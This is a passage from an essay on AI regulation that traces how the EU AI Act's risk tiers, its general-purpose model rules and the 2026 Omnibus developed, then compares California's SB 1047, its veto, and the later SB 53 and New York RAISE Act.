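4. The provider adds a CE mark, registers the program in a public database and watches for problems after sale. National authorities can demand documents, order a recall or impose fines.

The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000. For a hiring program, the compliance process gives a role to the provider, the employer who buys the program and the inspector, but none to the applicant whom the program rejects.

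### What a question about risk favours

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the American law professor Margot Kaminski compared the draft Act with American proposals and found lawmakers converging on the same tools. She argues that this was a choice, although it seldom looked like one. Lawmakers can deal with a danger in many ways, from a precautionary ban to a class action lawsuit. Once they describe the harms of AI as risks, they tend to choose risk regulation, especially impact assessments, in which a company predicts and records possible harms before it uses a system.

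Kaminski calls the problems that come with risk regulation its "policy baggage". Risk regulation usually assumes that people will adopt the technology, so regulators focus on repairing it. Kaminski calls this attitude "techno-correctionist", a word borrowed from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin, and Powles and Nissenbaum made a similar complaint about "solving" bias. Risk regulation also handles countable harms best. An error rate is easier to include in an assessment than the humiliation of someone whom a program wrongly flags as a cheat. Risk regulation can also make a political decision look technical, for instance when a company decides how many qualified applicants its program may wrongly reject. And it does not usually compensate the people harmed. A fine goes to the state, whereas a successful lawsuit pays the injured person and makes public a harm that the company failed to predict.

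The 2021 proposal supports much of this, since it gave people no right to complain, to sue or to have a decision explained. In October 2020 the Parliament had asked the Commission for laws on both AI ethics and civil liability for AI. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called the absence of the affected individual a blind spot. That autumn Belgium wrote, in comments to the Council of the EU (2021), that the proposal should already settle who is liable for harm caused by AI. It asked whether the user, the developer or the supplier would have to act, and warned that contracts might shift all the responsibility onto the user. The omission was a weak kind of non-decision, because others raised the matter and the drafters left it out. The Commission could also reply that a separate liability law was on its way.

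The top tier of the Act's risk pyramid was a list of bans, so the criticism that risk regulation ignores whether to use a technology at all fits the Act less well. But as part of a risk scale, the bans were as open to bargaining as the other tiers. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), which Slovenia wrote, extended the ban on social scoring to private companies and lengthened the list of purposes for which police could use live facial recognition. It also moved insurance into the high-risk tier and took police crime analytics out. Negotiators argued at length about which tier a use belonged in, which left less room to discuss whether tiers were the right approach.

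When the EU drafted the Act, its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already limited fully automated decisions about people and gave them rights over their data. As Kaminski acknowledges, that law combines risk regulation with individual rights. A European denied a loan by a program therefore had some protection that most Americans lacked, though not from the draft Act.

### The case for sorting by risk

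In *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a short version of the argument on Lawfare, Kaminski granted that there were good reasons for the approach. Harm from AI often comes from a whole system and affects many people, and its causes are hard to prove. Some harm has not happened yet, so nobody can sue over it. An applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications, and a court can do little for people who do not know they were affected. Checking a system before it is sold does not depend on a victim coming forward.

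Sorting by use had practical advantages too. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the European Parliament's official summary of the proposal, explains that this approach left most AI systems alone. A rule about scoring loan applicants can also outlast changes in technology, because it applies whether the software is a simple formula or a neural network. And the member states already had authorities and testing bodies for product safety. At an informal meeting in October 2021, the telecom ministers supported a single law for all sectors and asked mainly for clearer definitions and less paperwork. These advantages make a strong case for sorting by use when a tool has a single, steady purpose, such as looking for tumours in scans.

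Paul (2024), in *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"*, argues that none of this quite explains why the Commission was so attached to the idea of risk. Paul interpreted the policy documents and interviewed policy experts from the Commission and its expert group, according to the University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU's landmark AI Act*. Paul concludes that risk analysis let the Commission divide an unfamiliar field into parts. It could outlaw a few uses as a matter of values, promise tight control of some others and leave the rest to the market. This supported the Commission's desired brand of advanced, trustworthy European AI and helped it build a common market that could compete with the United States and China.

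The Act's opening lines fit this reading. They give its purpose as improving "the functioning of the internal market", and they stop member states from adding their own restrictions unless the Act allows them. But these lines are weaker evidence than they seem, because the EU has no general power to make laws about AI and rights. The Commission relied mainly on the EU's power to remove barriers to trade, so it had to justify the law in those terms whatever its motives were. Paul's interviews are better evidence, but they concern the Commission and its advisers and contain little about the Parliament, which had its own goals.

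If Paul is right, asking how risky each use is also appealed to the Commission because it could be for AI in some uses and against it in others. A question such as whether Europe wanted more AI would have forced a choice that the Commission preferred not to make.

### The system with no intended purpose

The scheme needed every system to have an intended purpose, but some had none. In June 2020, ten months before the proposal, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write, translate and answer questions. Nobody could use the list of high-risk purposes to classify "answers questions", because the answer might be a recipe or an assessment of a job applicant.

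The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021), dated 22 November, describes the Slovenian presidency's concern that a company might build general-purpose AI into another product while the original developer had little or no influence over whether that product complied with the Act. A week later the presidency proposed a new Article 52a, under which selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. The reason, according to an explanatory passage quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), was that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose".

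The law based duties on how risky each use was, which left out general-purpose systems. These systems had no particular use, so they had no risk level and no duties, without anyone having to argue that they were safe.

Whoever used the system for a high-risk purpose became the provider and took on all the duties. If a ten-person firm had built a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a large language model, it would have had to answer for the quality of training data it had never seen, while the model's developer would have had no duties toward it. Belgium's worry about responsibility shifting down the supply chain applied here too.

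France took over the presidency in January 2022 and tried a different approach. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, replaced Article 52a with three articles, 4a to 4c. A general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk purpose would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data and accuracy. Its provider would assess the system itself, keep the documentation for ten years, and help other companies that built products on it. The drafters kept the Act's method by redefining "intended purpose" as possible use for these systems.

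The French text also contained two large exemptions. The first covered providers whose instructions ruled out all high-risk uses, as long as they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. If they learned of "statistically significant trends of market misuse", they had to act against them. The second covered micro, small and medium-sized companies, which under EU definitions have fewer than 250 staff and modest revenue. They were exempt even if their model was very capable. A small company could release a risky product, since a small team at that time could build an AI system that millions of people used.

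The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Agence Europe reported in *EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* that the governments left it to the Commission to adapt the obligations for general-purpose systems later. This meant that neither ministers nor the elected Parliament would write the details.

The Parliament did not accept that. On 14 June 2023 it voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a version with separate duties for providers of "foundation models", its term for general-purpose AI models. They would have to:

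- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, before release and whatever the model's eventual use;
- check the data they trained on, and register the model in an EU database;
- reduce energy use and waste, a subject on which no senator in Washington had asked a question the month before;
- if the model generated content, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in its training data.

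The EU now sought to regulate the model itself. The change came after ChatGPT made the missing category visible, not from any reassessment of the risk tiers. How much ChatGPT mattered compared with lobbying and institutional rules is a separate question.

### "The application of AI and not the technology"

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated in private. In November 2023, when a deal seemed close, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They wrote that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology". They proposed that companies commit to codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails. Companies would face no penalties at first.

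Two and a half years earlier, the question "how risky is each use?" had been a way to organise the law, but the three governments now used it as a reason to keep something out. They had other arguments, mainly that strict rules would hold back European companies. But appealing to the Act's purpose let them present a dispute about who should carry a burden as a point of logic.

The argument for regulating uses rather than the technology has some logical force. The same model can help with homework or decide who gets a mortgage, and only the mortgage decision threatens anyone's livelihood. A duty tied to the technology would also fall on models that never do harm. But a flaw in a model passes into every product that other companies build on it, and those companies usually cannot see how the model was trained. Some dangers also don't come from a high-risk use in the Act's sense. For example,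 a criminal who asks a model for help in attacking a hospital's computers would not carry out the conformity assessment that the Act requires for high-risk uses. The paper's description was also out of date, since the Council's 2022 position already contained an article on general-purpose systems. France had drafted an early version of it.

The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note dated 28 November, lists foundation models among the topics still open just before the last round of talks. Negotiators met on 6 December and reached a deal late on 8 December. The deal went against the three countries on their main point by making the rules for models binding, but it partly accommodated them by letting companies rely on codes of practice to show that they comply.

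### A separate chapter for models

The final Act covers general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter, outside the risk pyramid. Providers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are exempt from most of the documentation requirements.

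Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful or widespread enough to affect the EU as a whole. Their providers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's public database of laws, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic sums that computers do with decimal numbers. To see how large this compute threshold is, imagine a chip that performs 10^15 operations every second:

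10^25 ÷ 10^15 = 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years

Ten thousand such chips would reach the threshold in about 12 days. Only a few companies could afford that when legislators set the threshold.

A model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its provider has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities, the quality of its training data and how many businesses use it, and can move the threshold as technology changes. This flexibility makes the threshold less crude than it seems, but it also gives the Commission a good deal of discretion. Two months after the deal, a California senator proposed a threshold ten times higher in a bill that relied much more heavily on size.

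The Act ended up with two questions, each used for cases the other doesn't settle, but a gap remains between them. A company can sell a chatbot that millions of people consult about their depression. If the company does not present it as a medical product, the chatbot stays out of the high-risk tier, and its users are private individuals with no duties under the Act. The provider of the underlying model must consider systemic risks, but bad advice to one person is hardly systemic. The outcome for finished products still depends on their intended purpose, which is written by the company selling them.

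### The person at the end of the process

Later negotiating positions also gave individuals some modest rights that had been left out. The Council's 2022 position let people complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. In 2023 the Parliament went further, proposing a right to challenge the authority's decision in court and a right to an explanation for people subject to a high-risk system.

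The final text includes rights to complain (Article 85) and to receive an explanation (Article 86), but drops the proposed new court remedy. Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take complaints into account but does not have to give each person a decision. Where an organisation relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the affected person can ask for clear and meaningful reasons. The Act also requires public bodies and some private ones to assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. These are gains for a law that began with no provision for the person affected, although the extra impact assessment tends to support Kaminski's point about which tools come most naturally.

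The EU handled liability separately, with less success. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in September 2022, 17 months after it proposed the AI Act. The directive would have helped injured people get evidence from companies and, in some cases, made courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Parliament and the Council never voted on it, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In 2024 the EU updated its general product-liability law to cover software, for products sold from 9 December 2026. Under that law, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but a job applicant can't claim it because a program passed her over for her sex.

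Belgium had asked in 2021 for liability rules to go into the Act itself. No one can know whether they would have survived there, but because the Act passed, they would at least have reached the final bargaining. A separate proposal could run out of time, even if the choice to separate it was not meant to block liability rules.

### How to simplify it

On 19 November 2025, nine months before most of its rules on high-risk uses were due to take effect, the Commission proposed changes to the Act. The proposal was part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package to amend several laws at once. The question was now how to make the Act simpler to apply.

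The Council's progress report of November 2021 already recorded complaints about an overly complex compliance system and its cost for small businesses, and several member states had asked for simplification before the law existed. The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, explains that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected" because technical standards were late and many member states had not set up their authorities on time.

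The delay was partly a result of the Act's design. In EU product-safety law, the legislature sets broad requirements and private standards bodies work out the details. A lift maker that follows a published standard, for example, is presumed to comply. Legislators used the same arrangement for AI, but the standards bodies had little settled practice to draw on. It was hard to specify what counts as adequate human oversight of a program that ranks asylum claims. A law that set simple prohibitions or left the details to courts would have had other defects, but it would not have had to wait for standards to be written.

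The dates changed as follows:

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date after the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses on the list, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, with the later dates as a limit. The Parliament and the Council fixed the dates instead, which gives companies certainty but guarantees the full delay. Talks then stalled over the list of regulated products, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that this held up a deal expected in late April. The final deal moved machinery out of the Act's main system and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements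 into the separate machinery law by August 2028. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original rules on high-risk uses would have started.

The postponement makes it difficult to accept the regulation's claim that simplification does not reduce the level of protection. A person who applies for a job in 2027 will have less protection than the 2024 Act provided for, and for some systems the loss will last. High-risk systems already on the market before the start date do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly, except those meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030. Moving the start date by 16 months therefore increases the number of hiring and credit programs that may never have to comply. The right to an explanation also depends on a system being high-risk, so it arguably covers little until December 2027.

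Other changes were smaller. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have sufficient "AI literacy", but they must still take measures to support it. Under strict conditions, more companies may now use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, to check their systems for bias, but the new rule does not require them to check. The Commission also wanted to end public registration of systems that fall into a listed area but that their providers judge not to be high-risk. The legislators kept registration but shortened the form.

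The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though the 2021 proposal did not include them. The rules for high-risk uses, which were the core of that proposal, will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

### The harm that a label did not fix

The 2021 proposal put deepfakes in the limited-risk tier and required anyone who made one to disclose that it was artificial. Disclosure makes sense if the problem is deception, as with a fake video of a politician. It does nothing for a woman whose face somebody has put into a pornographic film, since the harm is the same when everyone knows the film is fake.

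The problem was already known in 2021. Two years earlier Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, had found 14,678 of them online and classified 96 per cent as pornography made without the subject's consent. The EU still placed deepfakes in the transparency tier. It first responded to the problem in a 2024 directive on violence against women, which requires member states to make sharing such deepfakes a crime but places no duty on the maker of the software.

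The Omnibus brought the issue back to the AI Act, although the Commission's proposal had no ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. In January 2026, users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, which caused a public scandal. The scandal was a focusing event of the kind Kingdon described, because it confirmed an existing worry when a suitable bill was already open. A presidency note of 17 April by the Council of the EU (2026) records that the Parliament and the Council had agreed to ban such systems and to word the ban narrowly. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) shows that the Parliament added the ban to the Commission's text in its vote of 16 June.

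A new prohibition does not obviously make a law simpler. The regulation justifies its ban on faked pornography on the grounds that it gives providers and deployers (the organisations that use AI systems) clarity about their obligations, "thereby addressing implementation challenges". Legislators apparently felt they should present even this ban as an answer to the bill's question of how to make the law simpler.

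The ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. It does not cover cartoons. Users break the rule only if they set out to produce such material. Providers break it if they sell a system made for that purpose, or if their general system can be expected to produce such material repeatedly, without significant technical changes, and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse. These safeguards might include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports.

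Under this ban, the provider's stated purpose no longer decides whether a system is legal. An image generator sold for holiday cards can be illegal because of its design, training and capabilities. In 2021 the Slovenian presidency had reasoned that a system without an intended purpose should trigger no duties, but in 2026 the legislators imposed one on that kind of system. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. The Commission must consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs to change, but adding to it requires a new law.

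## What did California leave out by asking how large a model is?

In February 2024, two months after EU negotiators agreed on a compute threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models, California state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, proposed a bill that relied almost entirely on such a threshold. Senate Bill (SB) 1047 would have required developers of very large AI models to test whether the models could cause a catastrophe. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought size was the wrong thing to ask about.

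Wiener posed the question together with SB 1047's three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help write a bill and campaign for it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organisation had published a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war; Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group; and Encode Justice, a youth movement. Wiener published an outline in September 2023 to invite comments, but received few until the following spring.

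### Which models counted

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill, sets out Wiener's reasoning. The average performance of AI models rises fairly predictably with the computation used to train them, although performance on any single task is harder to predict. The largest models at the time had probably been trained with about 10^25 operations. Safety tests suggested that these models could not yet help anyone cause a catastrophe, but showed warning signs that much larger models might. A developer who went past 10^26 operations should therefore first check for that danger. President Biden's executive order used the same figure for its reporting rule.

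AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archive copy of the text after the August amendments, shows two conditions. The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and if that computation would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The two conditions could come apart. Suppose that a rented chip performs 10^15 operations every second:

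10^26 ÷ 10^15 = 10^11 seconds, or about 27.8 million chip-hours

$100 million ÷ 27.8 million = about $3.60 per chip-hour

If the chip rents for less than $3.60 an hour, training a model with exactly 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million, so the bill would not have covered it. Falling prices would have let developers use more and more computation beyond 10^26 operations before any duty applied. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computation threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

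The bill also had to decide who was responsible when one company retrained, or fine-tuned, another's model. In the August text, a company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new one. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, had already doubted the first figure. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one part in 65 million of the original text, but the bill moved responsibility only when fine-tuning used nearly a third of the computing threshold for a new model. The amount of computing worked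 tolerably as a measure for training a model from scratch, but it indicated very little about how easily someone could alter the model afterwards.

### What a developer had to do

The duties in the August text followed the life of a model:

1. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety protocol that specified its tests.
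2. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place.
3. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model.
4. Afterwards the developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance every year and, from 2026, pay for an annual independent audit.

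"Critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other comparably grave harms counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not. The bill also required companies that rented out very large amounts of computing power to know who their customers were, and included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

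Ari Kagan, a witness for one of the bill's sponsors, told the Assembly privacy committee in June that the bill addressed "an extremely narrow category of risks", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Chris Painter spoke for METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities and took no position on the bill. He said that testing took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, which is at most a few per cent of the cost of training a $100 million model.

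Wiener told the committee that people in the AI field had urged him to require a government licence, as OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed to the US Senate a year earlier. Others wanted strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it acted reasonably, or a right for private citizens to sue. Wiener rejected all three of these stronger measures. The American AI safety proposal with the strongest backing therefore lacked the right to sue, the remedy Senator Hawley had preferred in Washington.

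### Twelve versions

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists twelve printed versions of the bill, including the first and the last. An early change to the bill's coverage matters a great deal for the later argument about size. The March version also covered any model that could be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks. It included this test because developers were expected to get more out of each operation over time. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that nobody could tell what the test would mean in practice, and the Senate committee's staff agreed that it was unclear who would choose the benchmarks. By June the test had been removed and the $100 million condition added.

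The Assembly privacy committee then made the bill stricter in some ways. It removed an exemption for developers who certified in advance that a model was harmless, and it required outside audits. In August the Assembly softened the bill again, partly along lines that the AI company Anthropic had suggested. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm instead of giving "reasonable assurance" against it. The Assembly also dropped the planned enforcement division and the penalty of perjury for false safety reports. *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, reported that the attorney general could no longer sue for negligence before a catastrophe had happened. In exchange, developers would have to publish their safety protocols, which earlier versions had only required them to send to the state.

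The Senate passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed its amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the last amendments gave the industry much of what it had asked for.

### Cost and computation, or "actual risks"?

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that the key question was whether to regulate by cost and computation or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, so a law aimed at large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's "most basic functions" but ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

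SB 1047 used a model's size to decide who had to test it, and the tests were about the model's risks, so Newsom's choice between size and risk does not describe the bill very well. The developer of a huge but harmless model would have paid to test it and could then have released it.

Size has advantages for that first step. A developer knows roughly how much computation it plans to use before training starts, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. An inspector can check the figure against bills for chips and electricity. A list of risky uses can include only those the drafters have thought of. The threshold also spares small firms, including nearly all AI startups, according to the campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* At the June hearing, an opposing witness from a San Diego weather-forecasting company conceded that the bill would not cover its models.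 The witness feared indirect effects, because small firms build on what large ones release, and said that the company might one day spend $100 million on training over its lifetime. But the bill counted the cost of each model separately, so that total would not have brought the company under its rules.

The objection about small models is still strong, and the Chamber's coalition had raised it in April, when it called the definition both "overly broad and too narrow". In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had set their drug-discovery software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Making a weapon takes much more than proposing a molecule, but software of that kind needs only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. Biden's order had partly dealt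 with this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. SB 1047 adopted the order's 10^26 threshold but omitted the lower one for biological models.

General-purpose models weakened the link between size and ability too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek put the cost of the underlying model's final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but even several times that amount would have been well below SB 1047's $100 million threshold. The Assembly committee's staff had foreseen the problem, writing in June 2024 that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous. Only the bill's "similar performance" test might have covered such a model, and the drafters dropped it after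 industry complained that it was vague.

In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that the governor faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He also complained that Newsom's office had not offered this criticism while there was still time to amend the bill. The first point is less damaging than it sounds, because a rule can catch harmless things and miss dangerous ones at the same time. But in his veto message Newsom proposed no repair for either fault, such as a lower threshold for biological models or lighter duties for models that pass their tests. He promised to work on new legislation with the legislature and experts.

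Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people use AI. Regulating by use is difficult for general-purpose systems, as the EU found. A model that can help design a pathogen has no high-risk use until somebody uses it that way, so rules about use would come too late for the harms SB 1047 addressed. Such rules would suit other harms much better, and the legislature was considering a bill on those in the same months.

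### The bill about decisions

Assembly Bill (AB) 2930 would have regulated AI systems according to what they decided. Its author, the Democrat Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also chaired the committee that held the June hearing on SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024) described the bill as covering automated tools that make, or largely determine, decisions about the necessities of life, such as housing, education, employment and health care. Developers of these tools and the organisations using them would have had to assess their effects. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024), people would have gained the right to know that a tool was in use, to opt out of it and to receive an explanation. Politico's Eric He (2024), in *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again*, added that a company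 could not have deployed a tool that turned out to discriminate. Colorado passed a law with a similar focus that May, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) contrasted it with SB 1047 because it applied according to a system's use, not its complexity.

AB 2930 moved through the same legislature in the same months, as the record in LegiPlex shows:

| Date in 2024 | AB 2930 | SB 1047 |
| --- | --- | --- |
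| 21 May | Passed the Assembly, 50–14 | Passed the Senate, 32–1 |
| 2 July | Passed the Senate Judiciary Committee, 9–2 | Passed the Assembly Judiciary Committee, 9–1 |
| 15 August | Passed the Senate Appropriations Committee, 4–2, with amendments | Passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee, 11–3, with amendments |
| 28 August | Amended again on the Senate floor | Passed the Assembly, 48–16 |
| 31 August | Moved to the Senate's inactive file | Awaiting the governor |

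Werner (2024) reports in *California Lawmakers Propose AI Bill to Combat Algorithmic Bias* that amendments had by then narrowed AB 2930 mainly to employment. The bill would have done little for a tenant rejected by a screening program. The full Senate never voted on passing it, so in the strict sense it ended as a non-decision. Four weeks later Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because it ignored "critical decision-making", the subject of AB 2930. He did sign some laws about uses of AI that month, including one that stops health insurers from denying care based solely on an algorithm.

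There is only a little evidence that the question about size crowded out the question about discrimination. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin said of SB 1047 at the June hearing, "this is all we've been hearing about for the last six months". The staff analyses of the bill also quote at length from the Biden administration's principles against algorithmic discrimination, then move on to extinction without returning to discrimination, much as Schiff found that federal documents put ethics in their introductions. But discrimination had its own bill, AB 2930, with its own hearings, votes and opponents. An earlier version had failed in 2023 amid broad industry opposition, before SB 1047 existed. Wiener never claimed that SB 1047 covered discrimination, and his statement to the Senate committee said that the bill "will not address all of AI's risks and harms".

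Bauer-Kahan introduced a successor bill, AB 1018, which passed the Assembly in 2025 but again stalled in the Senate that September. Regulators moved faster. In October 2025 the state's Civil Rights Council brought in rules confirming that employment discrimination law applies to automated hiring tools and requiring employers to keep records of their use. The state privacy agency wrote rules that will, from January 2027, make businesses tell people when automated tools make significant decisions about them and, with exceptions, let them opt out. Neither agency needed a new law, because the council already had jurisdiction over discrimination and the privacy agency over personal data.

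### Workers and companies

SB 1047 offered little to people who work in or alongside AI, although unions supported it. A representative of the Service Employees International Union arrived late to the June hearing and gave only her name and her union's support. The bill's main provision for workers barred developers, and their contractors and subcontractors, from punishing employees who reported an unreasonable risk to the attorney general. Someone whom a subcontractor paid to label violent images could therefore have reported a dangerous model, but the bill did not address that person's pay, hours or mental health. No legislator or witness at that hearing raised those conditions. They seem to have been left out because nobody connected them with a bill about model size, rather than because anyone suppressed a demand to include them.

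In 2025 the legislature did address employers' use of AI to manage people. It passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have required human review when employers relied mainly on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Newsom vetoed it that October as too broad, although it regulated a specific use of AI and he had objected the year before that SB 1047 did not address uses.

Supporters of SB 1047 talked constantly about the conduct of AI companies as a whole, but the bill's duties applied one model at a time. The Assembly committee's analysis begins with an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that their employers had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Some of the bill's duties covered models that a developer used only for its own work. But a firm could train any number of models just below the threshold, hold dangerous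 know-how in its staff and files, and have careless management, all without triggering the bill's duties.

### From the model to the company

In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had been a prominent critic of SB 1047, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor. They proposed entity-level regulation, in which the rules depend on the company developing the model.

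Ball and Ramakrishnan found fault with both sides of the veto debate. They argued that training computation was becoming a worse guide to a model's ability, because developers were getting large gains from further training after the main run and from letting models reason for longer before answering. Rules about uses would burden the many businesses that apply AI, and could not reach dangers that arise inside a laboratory before it sells anything, such as theft of the model. They suggested that the law cover companies by their total spending on AI research and development, possibly with a threshold of a billion dollars a year, and look at how each company handled security, testing and the internal use of its systems. Financial regulators similarly examine a bank's management and reserves as well as its individual loans.

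California arrived at a partly similar rule in a different way. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that Newsom had enlisted experts to help design protections. In their report, also from June 2025, the experts were sceptical of thresholds based only on a developer's size. They considered computation the most useful measure of cost, provided that lawmakers combined it with other measures.

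Wiener had meanwhile introduced SB 53, which would mainly require developers to be transparent. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended it so that a "large developer" needed annual revenue above $100 million as well as a model above the compute threshold. The committee said this was "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", which was the old worry about SB 1047 and not a new theory of how to regulate companies. In September, according to the committee, further amendments to meet opponents' concerns raised the figure to $500 million and dropped independent audits. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

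SB 53 uses two thresholds, one for computing and one for revenue. A company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. The heaviest duties apply only if the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They also must not punish whistleblowers. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

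New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, was at first closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered companies based on their total spending on computation for their largest models, the kind of sum that had worried the weather forecaster in Sacramento. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of changes that brought it close to SB 53.

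| Measure | Which developers it covers | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | Any with a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Test for critical harm; hold back unreasonably risky models | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Any with a model above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
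| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Those with such a model and more than $100 million of total spending on training them | Write a safety plan; hold back unreasonably risky models | Amendments replaced it |
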